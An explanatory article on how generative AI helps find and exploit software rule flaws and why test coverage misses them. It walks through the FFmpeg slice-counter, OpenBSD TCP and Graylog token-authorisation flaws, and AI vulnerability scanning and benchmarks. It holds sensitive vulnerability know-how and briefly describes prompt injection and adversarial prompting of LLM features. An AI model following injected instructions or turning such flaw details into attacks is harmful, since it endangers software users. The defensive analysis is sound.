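# How generative AI helps people exploit software rules and edge cases, and why test coverage misses it

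## Software rules, test coverage and what changes when a user is hostile

A policy is a rule that a software product should enforce, such as a daily spending limit in a bank's app or a requirement that only an account's owner can reset its password. In a policy bypass, someone uses the forms, buttons and messages available to every user to get a result that the policy forbids. The cause is often a business-logic flaw, a defect that lets an ordinary operation break a rule specific to the application, usually without a crash or an error message to alert anyone.

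Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or actions on request, has made it easier to bypass software policies. Companies test their products before release, and many measure coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or other listed items that the tests exercise. A policy can be badly broken even when coverage is high. The reasons are older than generative AI, and most concern what a test checks and who is using the product.

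Some flaws appear only in edge cases, which are inputs, states or sequences of actions that the product allows but the designers did not plan for because they are so unusual. Ordinary users occasionally reach edge cases by accident, but an adversarial user chooses actions to make the product fail in ways that benefit them.

A policy does not have to be written down. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) counted any departure from the requirements as a security breach, even if the requirement was only one that people could "reasonably expect". They wanted a standard outside the formal specification because the specification might itself be wrong.

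### What a test checks and what coverage counts

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, describes every test as having four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The review gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Nobody can tell from the output alone that this is correct, so the rule about centuries has to come from outside the program.

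Coverage measures only which code ran, not the oracle that judges the result. The developers of SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, explain the two common measures with a line of code that adds one to a counter if *a* is greater than *b* and *c* is not 25. Line coverage (they call it statement coverage) counts the line once any test runs it, even if the condition was false in every test and the counter never changed. Branch coverage is stricter. Between them, the tests must take both paths at each point where the program can go two ways, so this line needs at least three tests.

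SQLite's core has full branch coverage, and the project has 590 times as much test code as product code. The developers think this much testing would probably not be worthwhile for a typical application. They also rely heavily on fuzzing, running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer from 2014, keeps any input that sends the program down a new path and makes variants of it, so it gradually reaches parts of the program that no designer had in mind. One of SQLite's own fuzzers runs about 500 million cases a day.

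SQLite's developers found that full test coverage and fuzzing conflict. Aiming for full coverage discourages defensive code, such as a check for a situation that should never arise, because no test can reach that code and it lowers the coverage figure. But fuzzers are good at finding such situations, and then the missing check matters. In the developers' experience, full coverage produces code that holds up in normal use, while fuzzing produces code that holds up against malicious attack.

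That is a fair summary for a database engine, where an attack often causes a crash or corrupts a file, but it carries over poorly to business rules. The same developers note that most fuzzers look only for crashes and other anomalies that a machine can easily detect. Finding wrong answers takes a better oracle, and SQLite has one. A separate set of 7.2 million queries runs on SQLite and on four other database systems, and the answers must agree. A shop can't test its refund rules this way because it has no other system with the same policy to compare against.

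### A payment limit that passes its tests

Suppose that a payment app has the policy that a customer may pay out at most 100 a day, and that the programmer writes the check like this:

```
receive a request to pay AMOUNT
if AMOUNT is more than 100
    refuse
otherwise
    pay AMOUNT
```

A tester tries a payment of 60, which the app accepts, and one of 150, which it refuses. Both results are correct. Together, the two tests run every line and both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100 per cent. Then a customer pays 60 in the morning and 60 in the afternoon. The app compares each payment with 100 and accepts both, so 120 leaves the account in a day.

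The programmer could repair the app by making it keep a running total for the day and compare that total plus the new amount with 100. The same two tests would still pass and cover all the code, so in this small example coverage is 100 per cent with or without the fault. A test that pays 60, tries to pay another 60, and passes only if the app refuses would tell the two versions apart. A test that attempts something forbidden and passes only if the product refuses is called a negative test, and the coverage report does not show that one is needed.

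Full coverage can hide a broken policy in three ways, and it helps to keep them separate because each calls for a different remedy.

The tests may have run the faulty code, but only with harmless values or in a harmless order. Even the repaired app may have such a fault. If two requests for 60 arrive at almost the same moment, the app may read the day's total for both before adding either, and so accept both. A tester who sends one request at a time can run those lines repeatedly without triggering the fault.

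A real flaw in SQLite depended on values rather than timing. The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, affected aggregate queries, which compute things like sums and averages, and SQLite's developers fixed it in 2025. Openwall (2025), a security project whose mailing list carried the details, quotes Google's finding that the flaw appears only when such a query refers to more than 32,767 columns, the largest value a signed 16-bit number can hold. The program truncates a column index above that value and may then read past the end of an array. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, places the flaw in a file called expr.c. This file is part of the core for which the developers report full branch coverage. They also test both sides of the limits they have defined, such as the maximum number of columns in a table, but such tests help only with limits that somebody has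 noticed.

A test can also use exactly the harmful values and still pass, because no oracle checks the rule. Suppose another tester at the payment company is working on the page that lists past payments. The test makes two payments of 60 on the unrepaired app and checks that both appear in the list. They do, so the test passes even though the app has violated the policy. Trying more inputs would not help. A fuzzer could make a million payments and report nothing, since the app does not crash when it overspends.

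Sometimes nobody wrote the rule into the code. The unrepaired app, for example, has no line that adds up the day's payments. A coverage tool can mark a line that no test has run, but not a line that is missing. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example in which a program calls a function with three possible results: success, a fatal error and a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests of the fatal error and of success give 100 per cent coverage. Only a test of the recoverable error exposes the bug, but that test looks redundant because it doesn't increase coverage.

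A missing rule of this sort once cost a large British bank money. Anderson and Needham describe the case, from the first half of the 1990s or earlier, in *Programming Satan's Computer*. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while the central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine compared that PIN with the one the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account, so a thief could change the account number on his own card and withdraw a stranger's money using his own PIN. A test of the comparison would have passed, since the machine accepted the right PIN and refused a wrong one. The thief needed a card encoder, so this was more than a misuse of ordinary features, but the failure to link the person to the account was the same kind of omission, and encrypting the PIN did not make up for it.

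### Rare failures and deliberate ones

In the payment example, the harmful input is two payments of 60 in a day, which is fairly common. But many faults need much more unusual inputs or actions, and a sensible company puts off fixing a fault that almost no user will trigger. Whether that is safe depends on how often each kind of input or action occurs among the product's users. This is the usage profile, which reliability engineers call the operational profile.

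Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the standard calculation. For every possible request *x*, let *P(x)* be the share of requests that are *x*, and let *F(x)* be 1 if the product fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The chance that the next request fails is then

*p* = the sum over all *x* of *P(x)* × *F(x)*.

The program determines *F*, and the users determine *P*. So two groups of users can run identical software and see very different failure rates.

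If a product receives ten million requests a day and one request in a billion fails, the expected number of failures is 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.01 a day. That is about one accidental failure every 100 days, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that a given 100 days will pass with no failure. For most purposes this is a very good product. But a user who knows which request fails can cause the failure at will, without any change to the code. This user's profile puts all its weight on that request, so *P(x)* is 1 where *F(x)* is 1, and *p* is 1.

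Real faults can be even rarer. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, where about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. If failures are accidents, an engineer with limited time should start with the five-year fault. That ranking has no basis when a user is hostile, because any one of the hundred rare faults may be enough for an attack. The difficulty of finding a fault and its value to the person who finds it then matter instead of how often it causes a failure by accident.

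If *n* independent random tests all pass, they support a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, which statisticians call the "rule of three". If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to *e* to the power −*np*, which drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. A thousand clean tests therefore support a claim of at most three failures in a thousand. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. The product with ten million requests a day would take 300 days to receive that many requests.

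Even then, the bound holds only for the profile that the testers sampled, because the derivation assumes that each test is a random draw from the same *P* that will apply in use. Ray and Thakkar state that their analysis assumes an exactly known distribution of inputs. A hostile user replaces *P*, so three billion runs without a failure on ordinary requests put no useful limit on how often the product fails for someone who sends only unusual ones.

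The paper's worked example is a toy safety monitor that receives mostly small numbers. It could fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57 per cent of its traffic, so it is at least 99.43 per cent reliable even if it fails on all of them. The paper's method uses a solver to prove that every input below 50 is safe and then samples only the rest, which can save an enormous number of tests. The proof holds for hostile users too, because the program never fails on inputs below 50, however often they turn up. But the 0.57 per cent figure describes ordinary traffic, and an attacker would send only inputs of 50 or more. A proof also needs somebody to state the property correctly, so it does not supply a policy that the company forgot.

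Attackers also learn, dropping attacks that fail and inventing others that the system's owner had not imagined. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed usage profile that reliability engineers rely on. They proposed measuring security by effort instead of time, counting how much money, skill and patience an attacker must use before the next breach. On this view, even a failed attempt can help the attacker, since ruling out half of the possible passwords leaves half as many to try.

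They were not sure that attacks and accidents differ as much as they seem to. They pointed out that both look much alike to the owner, because both involve an input the owner had not thought of. This seems right for the first occurrence, but less so for later ones. An accident that happens once in 100 days will probably take about another 100 days to happen again, whereas a person who has found a way past a policy can repeat it the same afternoon or tell others. They also observed in the same paper that some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little extra effort.

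Defenders have to spread a limited budget over the whole product, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target and keep trying. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that the exploits that matter tend to lie on paths that are rare in both normal operation and testing, such as error handling, unusual combinations of privileges, or events that need exact timing. He adds that when a defender's search finds nothing, it has often just not reached the flaw.

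### Three roles for generative AI

If security is a matter of the attacker's effort, then the question about generative AI is which efforts it makes cheaper.

Generative AI helps a hostile user most plainly in the search for flaws. Someone who knew nothing about the product in the example and sent random requests from the ordinary profile would need about a billion attempts on average to hit the failing one. Someone who can read the code, or who understands what a feature is for and where its designer may have been careless, needs far fewer. Language models can do this kind of reading at scale. Google's Big Sleep, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools or operating software), helped find the SQLite flaw with the 32,767 columns. Walker (2025) says in Google's announcement, *A summer of security*, that the flaw was known only to "threat actors" and was at risk of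 being exploited, and that Big Sleep discovered it with the help of Google's intelligence about them. The register entry published by CIRCL credits a human analyst at Google "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

In that case the defenders found the flaw in time. Anyone with a capable model can run the same kind of search, and Livshits expects the advantage to go to whichever side has the stronger model, the better hardware or some insight into where to look. He adds that code that withstands this year's models may not withstand next year's. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the program hasn't changed.

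Generative AI's second role is to forge the evidence that a product relies on, or to imitate a human user. Many policies depend on facts that software cannot observe. A shop may want to refund only damaged goods, but its software cannot inspect them, so it pays the refund if the customer attaches a photograph. This was tolerable for a long time because a convincing fake took more work than most refunds were worth, but an image generator removes that work. Similarly, a site may try to keep out automated programs by checking how visitors behave, but an AI agent can click and type its way through the screens made for customers.

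A test with a photograph and a test without one cover both branches of the refund code, and both give the result the programmer intended, as they did ten years ago. The tests don't detect that a photograph is now weaker evidence of damage, because the code never checked whether the photograph showed real damage.

In its third role, the AI is a language model that a company has built into its product to answer customers, look up records or take actions on their behalf. A hostile user can try to persuade the model to act wrongly. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, writes that adversarial prompts "can turn otherwise unlikely failure modes into probable events". This is the usage-profile argument applied to inputs that are sentences. The instructions need not come directly from the user. In what engineers call prompt injection, the model follows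 instructions in a document or web page that it reads during its work.

Coverage is even less informative in this case because the decision takes place in the model, which has no identifiable branch for the policy. The program around the model may be only a few lines that pass a message in and carry out the reply, and a handful of polite test conversations will run all of them. Wording can also matter a great deal. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. Newer models may well be less sensitive to such changes, but an attacker can try one phrasing after another. Zhou also notes that a machine-learning system may give different outputs for the same input, so a request that the product refused during a negative test may still go through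 on a later attempt.

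## The FFmpeg flaw: a line of code tested millions of times

FFmpeg is a code library for reading and writing video and images, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Few programs have had more testing. By January 2014, Google had been fuzzing FFmpeg continuously for two years (Google, 2014). Google's later service OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source projects around the clock, found 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg in its first five months (Google, 2017).

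On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in FFmpeg that everyone had missed for 16 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common.

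When FFmpeg decodes a video file, it should write only to the memory it has set aside for that task. The flaw broke this basic rule. A program that writes outside that memory may crash, and in the worst case an attacker can take control of it.

### Two meanings for one number

The flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a popular video format. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw works.

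An H.264 frame is divided into 16-by-16-pixel squares called macroblocks, and a run of macroblocks forms a slice. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring macroblock, but it may use them only if both macroblocks belong to the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table of the slice number for every position in the frame.

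Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg sets every entry to the maximum, 65,535. The programmers meant this value to mark a position that no slice owns yet. The table also has padding entries for positions just outside the frame. No slice ever owns those positions, so their entries stay at 65,535.

The slice counter is a separate 32-bit variable that starts at 0 and has no enforced upper limit. A frame with 65,535 slices uses the numbers 0 to 65,534, which all differ from the "no owner" value. One more slice would be numbered 65,535, the same as that value. The table below shows what happens when the decoder checks for a neighbour to the left of a macroblock at the frame's left edge, where there is none.

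| Slice being decoded | Its number | Entry for the position outside the frame | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 7 | 65,535 | Different, so FFmpeg ignores the position |
| 65,535th | 65,534 | 65,535 | Different, so FFmpeg ignores the position |
| 65,536th | 65,535 | 65,535 | Equal, so FFmpeg treats the position as a real neighbour |

In the last row the decoder goes on to write outside its memory, and the process crashes.

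Ordinary video uses far fewer slices per frame. A 4K frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels holds 240 × 135 = 32,400 macroblocks, so even an encoder that gave each macroblock its own slice would use fewer than half of the available slice numbers. Anyone who makes a file with 65,536 slices in one frame is almost certainly doing so deliberately.

FFmpeg began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, when it gained its H.264 decoder. A reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned the bug into a vulnerability.

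### What the five million hits recorded

Reduced to its logic, the check looks like this:

```
if the OWNER of the neighbouring position equals MY SLICE
    use the neighbour
otherwise
    ignore the neighbour
```

Anthropic does not say which line it means, but the problem is the same for any line in this part of the decoder. In an ordinary frame with two slices, neighbours match within a slice but not across the boundary, so that one frame takes both paths through the check. Line coverage and branch coverage are then complete for the check, and testing more videos cannot increase either.

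A coverage tool records that the comparison ran and whether the two numbers matched, but not the numbers themselves. It therefore can't distinguish a correct match between two macroblocks of slice 3 from a false match between slice 65,535 and a position that belongs to no slice.

Five million executions may also be less testing than it sounds. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,160 macroblocks, counting the partly filled row at the bottom. If the line runs once per macroblock, five million executions cover about 613 frames, or roughly 25 seconds of film. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure, and it may have counted test files instead, which would mean far more testing. Either way, finding the flaw depended on how many slices a file had, so testing more files of the same kind would not have helped.

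Fuzzers are meant to test programs on more than ordinary files, but the usual ones, like American Fuzzy Lop, build new tests only from inputs that take a new path through the code. A frame with 1,000 slices and a frame with 60,000 run the same branches, so the fuzzer doesn't favor the second, although it is much closer to causing the crash.

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* illustrates this with a small web server. A fuzzer ran one of its functions 1,910 times and found nothing, yet the function divides by zero whenever a field in the client's request is exactly 4,312. The article recommends measuring "value coverage", the range of values a variable has taken during the tests. Since a 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values, the tester divides them into ranges and makes the fuzzer treat each range as a separate path. The number of paths still grows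 so fast that this is practical only for a few variables chosen as important.

In FFmpeg, someone would have had to already suspect the slice counter to choose it. Some fuzzers track both sides of every comparison, and one of these might well detect the 65,535. But the slice number is a count, so copying 65,535 into the file would not change it, and the fuzzer would still have to produce all the slices.

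Input size is another obstacle for the fuzzer. GitHub notes that most fuzzers cap the length of an input. AFL's cap is 1 MB, which leaves 16 bytes for each of 65,536 slices. Fuzzers also tend to stop each run after about 1 to 10 milliseconds. Some flaws appear only far beyond these limits. One in libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, needs an input larger than 2 GB. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, appears only after a counter has gone up 2³² times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration. GitHub acknowledges that fuzzing has no effective strategy for either kind of flaw yet, and suggests other methods, including having people read the code.

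Some old bugs go unnoticed simply because tests reach too little of the code. OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed GStreamer, a media framework that comes with the GNOME desktop, for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The fuzzers reached only about 19 per cent of the code. That figure was reason enough to expect missed bugs, but nobody had acted on it. Any coverage report would, by contrast, have shown the H.264 check as covered.

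### An impossible condition in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A stranger could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that most internet services use to deliver data complete and in order. It combines two separate defects with a third problem in the arithmetic that connects them, whereas the FFmpeg flaw involves only one counter that runs too high.

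TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiving machine acknowledges the ones that arrive. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported selective acknowledgements, which let a receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the holes, here bytes 11 to 14. When another acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD removes any hole that the acknowledgement covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further along, OpenBSD adds a hole to the end of the list.

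Carlini and colleagues describe the first defect as a missing check. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but didn't check the start. The omission is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The other defect is in the list. If a single acknowledgement both removes the only hole and adds a new one, the program tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This looked impossible, because the range would have to start at or before the hole to remove it, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one, and that byte lies beyond the hole.

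TCP's arithmetic allows a number to be both before the start of the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after the largest, so "before" and "after" work as they do on a clock face. OpenBSD subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result to determine which way round the dial is shorter. Suppose that, on a 12-hour dial, the hole starts at 1 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3. Then 8 is five hours before 1 and also five hours after 3. This never happens in ordinary traffic, because genuine byte numbers are always close together. But OpenBSD did not check the start of the range, so an attacker could put it on the far side of the dial.

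Coverage would have been little help here either, though for a different reason. Ordinary traffic makes OpenBSD remove holes and add holes, so both pieces of code would count as tested. The crash happens only when OpenBSD does both in one pass with nothing left in the list. A careful engineer listing the possible combinations might have ruled this one out, because the proof that it cannot happen is quite convincing until one remembers that the numbers wrap around. A coverage tool also cannot mark the missing check on the start of the range, because there is no line of code for it.

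### Reading, guessing and running

Carlini and colleagues used the same fairly simple procedure for both programs. They placed the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short, general request to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it. It repeats these steps as needed, sometimes adding debugging code. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.

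The team ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same bug. The model had first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A final copy reviewed each report and discarded bugs that were real but trivial.

A fuzzer has to reach the crash through inputs that come gradually closer to it, but someone reading the code can skip those steps. A reader who sees a 32-bit counter next to a 16-bit table can ask what happens when the counter exceeds what the table can hold, then build one input file to find out. Human reviewers could have done this at any time since 2010, but people get bored, and the model can repeat the process for one source file after another.

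Running the program matters as much as reading it, because language models also produce convincing descriptions of bugs that do not exist. The team used AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks a program's use of memory as it runs and stops it at the first illegal access. It works as a test oracle without information about H.264 or what the picture should look like. The team had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg when using it. Earlier, they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

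They say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check. Their success rates therefore apply to the kind of flaw that is easiest to confirm, and are weak evidence about flaws that cause no crash.

The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also found several other vulnerabilities. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Still, if security depends on how much effort an attack takes, $20,000 is not much to spend to find a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years.

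On one internal benchmark, the team gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, about one in every 12 attempts. It reached the top level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets, or about one in 700. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third.

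Other flaws are more dangerous than the two famous ones. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The OpenBSD flaw lets a remote attacker crash machines repeatedly, but not take control of them.

### False alarms and the case of curl

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had published one reassuring figure, that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but it had not published how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code. The worry was reasonable, because independent research on similar models, cited by Schneier and Lie, found that systems that caught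 nearly every real bug also described plausible bugs in code that programmers had already fixed.

In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had then examined. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. The model therefore seems to be better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes another FFmpeg flaw, in which a crafted file makes FFmpeg read memory one byte before the start of a buffer. Claude rated this flaw critical, and the outside firm rated it medium.

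By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed an impressive 94.2 per cent of those, but this isn't the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked for. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) do not intend to fix. More importantly, the firms have reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates. The programme gives priority to those that seem most serious, and nobody has published a rate for the rest.

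The best-known dissent comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes a report he received on 6 May, after someone with access had run Mythos Preview on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, Stenberg and his colleagues judged only one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug.

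He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that this one was much better. He cautioned that he could speak for only one program, and that the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. He still thought that all the modern models find flaws far better than traditional code analysers. The same report also listed about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms among them.

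The FFmpeg search had a clean record and the curl search had three false positives out of five, but the two searches checked their findings differently. The curl search found no memory errors, and it confirmed each suspicion by rereading the source code. A crash settles whether a program has misused its memory, but whether some odd behaviour in curl is a vulnerability depends on what its developers have promised users, so Stenberg's team had to consult the documentation and use their own judgement. This suggests that the very low error rates come from the model and AddressSanitizer together, and one should not expect them from the model alone.

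A curl release after the scan fixed 18 vulnerabilities, 14 of low severity and four of medium, including one that was 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits a community effort that followed the single Mythos finding.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which is about a different AI scanning project, Stenberg also observes that AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into. He considers many of them less important for that reason, and in curl's case the severity was low anyway. But ordinary viewers are unlikely to have run into a frame with 65,536 slices either.

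### Cheaper searches and slow repairs

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start. The size of that head start is doubtful, because others soon found more flaws in FFmpeg without the model. In June 2026 the security company depthfirst reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in it, after Google and Anthropic had both searched the same code. According to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the search cost about $1,000 and used only models available to the company, which did not include Mythos Preview. Several of the flaws had been in the code for 15 to 20 years.

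depthfirst's agent first works out where an attacker's data can enter FFmpeg, then follows that data through the code. It must confirm each suspected flaw by running the program on an actual input, a safeguard that Carlini and colleagues also used. depthfirst emphasizes that it spent a tenth of the $10,000 that Anthropic did. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic had not yet disclosed everything that money had produced, and depthfirst has a product to sell. But even if the true cost were several times higher, a single determined person could afford it.

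AISLE, another company that sells such a service, found 28 more valid security bugs in FFmpeg in July and August. One dates from 2007 and overflows a buffer when a file has more streams than the programmer allowed for. Another occurs when FFmpeg writes more data units of one type than the field that counts them can hold. As with the slice flaw, both involve a file that contains more of something than anyone expected. Both also occur when FFmpeg writes files, and GitHub's article had warned that testers of media software concentrate on how it reads files and neglect how it writes them.

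Finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calculated in June that only 1,596 of Anthropic's 23,019 candidate flaws had reached maintainers. At that pace the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear, and he expected other people, some of them hostile, to find many of the same flaws in the meantime. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight. Some maintainers had asked the company in the spring to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

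## The Graylog flaw: an ordinary request that breaks an access rule

A general tool like AddressSanitizer could confirm the FFmpeg flaw, but rules about who may do what differ between products. Graylog, a program companies use to collect and search their computers' logs, failed to enforce one of its access rules for about eight weeks in 2025.

Other programs can connect to Graylog with an access token, a secret string that replaces a username and password. Anyone who holds a token can do whatever its owner can do, so an ordinary user may create tokens only for their own account. Administrators can also create them for other users, according to Graylog's *REST API Access Tokens*.

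On 28 April 2025, Graylog (2025) released version 6.2 with new controls on tokens, including expiry dates and a setting that lets only administrators create them. The same version introduced the flaw. In a notice on 24 June, Graylog (2025) warned that anyone with an account could create a token for the local administrator, or for any other user whose ID they knew, and told customers to install a fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2025-53106 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

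### A request that involves two people

A token request involves a caller, who sends it, and an owner, whose account the token will open. They are usually the same person. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, explain that Graylog looked up the requested owner but checked only the caller's permission to create tokens. Reduced to its logic, the check looked like this:

```
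receive a request from CALLER to create a token for OWNER
if CALLER may not create tokens
    refuse
otherwise
    create a token for OWNER
```

The missing condition is that the caller must be the owner or an administrator. The table shows four requests that a tester might try.

| Caller | Owner of the new token | Policy | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User without permission to create tokens | Same user | Refuse | Refuses |
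| Ordinary user | Same user | Create | Creates |
| Administrator | Another user | Create | Creates |
| Ordinary user | Administrator | Refuse | Creates |

As with the payment app, the first two rows, one refused request and one permitted request, already give full coverage. The third row also passes. Only the fourth exposes the flaw, but the tester must know that the request should have failed, because Graylog returns the same success response as it does for an ordinary user's own token.

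OSV's *CVE-2025-53106* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the functions involved in the repair. One is a negative test called "regularUserCannotCreateTokensForOtherUsers", shown in the fourth row of the table. The entry does not show whether Graylog's developers wrote this test for the repair or changed an existing one. If the test already existed, it presumably passed while the rule was broken, which would mean it didn't check what its name describes.

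Graylog told customers to check whether anyone had used the flaw by searching their audit logs for new tokens and comparing each token's creator with the person it was for. The two should usually match, though Graylog warned of legitimate exceptions. The free edition keeps no audit log, so its users had to look for suspicious requests in any logs they had from other equipment.

The repair covered creating tokens but not deleting them. OSV's *CVE-2026-55867* (2026) describes another flaw in the same file, also present since version 6.2.0, which became public in August 2026. Before deleting a token, Graylog checked that the user was allowed to delete tokens for the account named in the request, but not that the token belonged to that account. An ordinary user could therefore delete an administrator's token. This flaw is less serious, with a score of 5.3, because the user never sees the token,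 but deleting it can cut off programs that rely on it.

### Three tiers of flaw

Yang and colleagues sort software flaws into three tiers by how much the broken rule depends on the application. Low-level flaws, including the one in FFmpeg, break rules of the language's runtime, such as those for memory and threads. Generic application flaws involve components that many programs share, such as databases, file systems and command shells. For example, a website has a flaw if a visitor can get it to run their text as a database command, whatever the site is for.

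Business-logic flaws, such as Graylog's, depend most on the application. Graylog's administrators can legitimately create tokens for other people, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing Graylog's policy on who may do this. Such a policy may exist only in a manual, in the developers' heads or, if the product has a built-in language model, in plain-language instructions to that model.

A person seems to have found the Graylog flaw first. *Improper Authorization Affecting org.graylog2:graylog2-server package* (2025), an entry in the security company Snyk's database, credits Othello Maurer. The flaw is relevant to generative AI because Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University included it in AnonVul, a benchmark they published in October 2026 to measure whether AI agents can find business-logic flaws themselves.

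### How AnonVul works

The benchmark contains 132 flaws in software written in nine languages. Yang and colleagues took them from public advisories issued between January 2025 and the start of March 2026. For each flaw, they built a running copy of the vulnerable software and a patched copy. They also wrote a reference attack that succeeds only on the vulnerable copy, which proves that the flaw exists.

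A model may have read about public flaws in training, so an agent that recognises Graylog might recall the advisory instead of working out the flaw. To reduce this risk, the team removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows. The team renamed Graylog "operations-console" and changed more than a dozen other details, and the rate at which agents found its flaw fell by 40 per cent. In one run before the change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw and also tried to recall "known Graylog vulnerabilities". The only advisory number it produced had the wrong year and X's in place of the last digits.

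The benchmark also has to detect successful attacks, and a success response from the software doesn't prove that an attack worked. AnonVul uses relational oracles, which check the relation between the person making a request and what they obtain. The Graylog oracle reports a violation only if a caller without the necessary authority gets a real token for someone else's account. It identifies the caller and the owner from a recording of the agent's requests and sends no requests of its own. Graylog asked its customers to make much the same comparison by hand.

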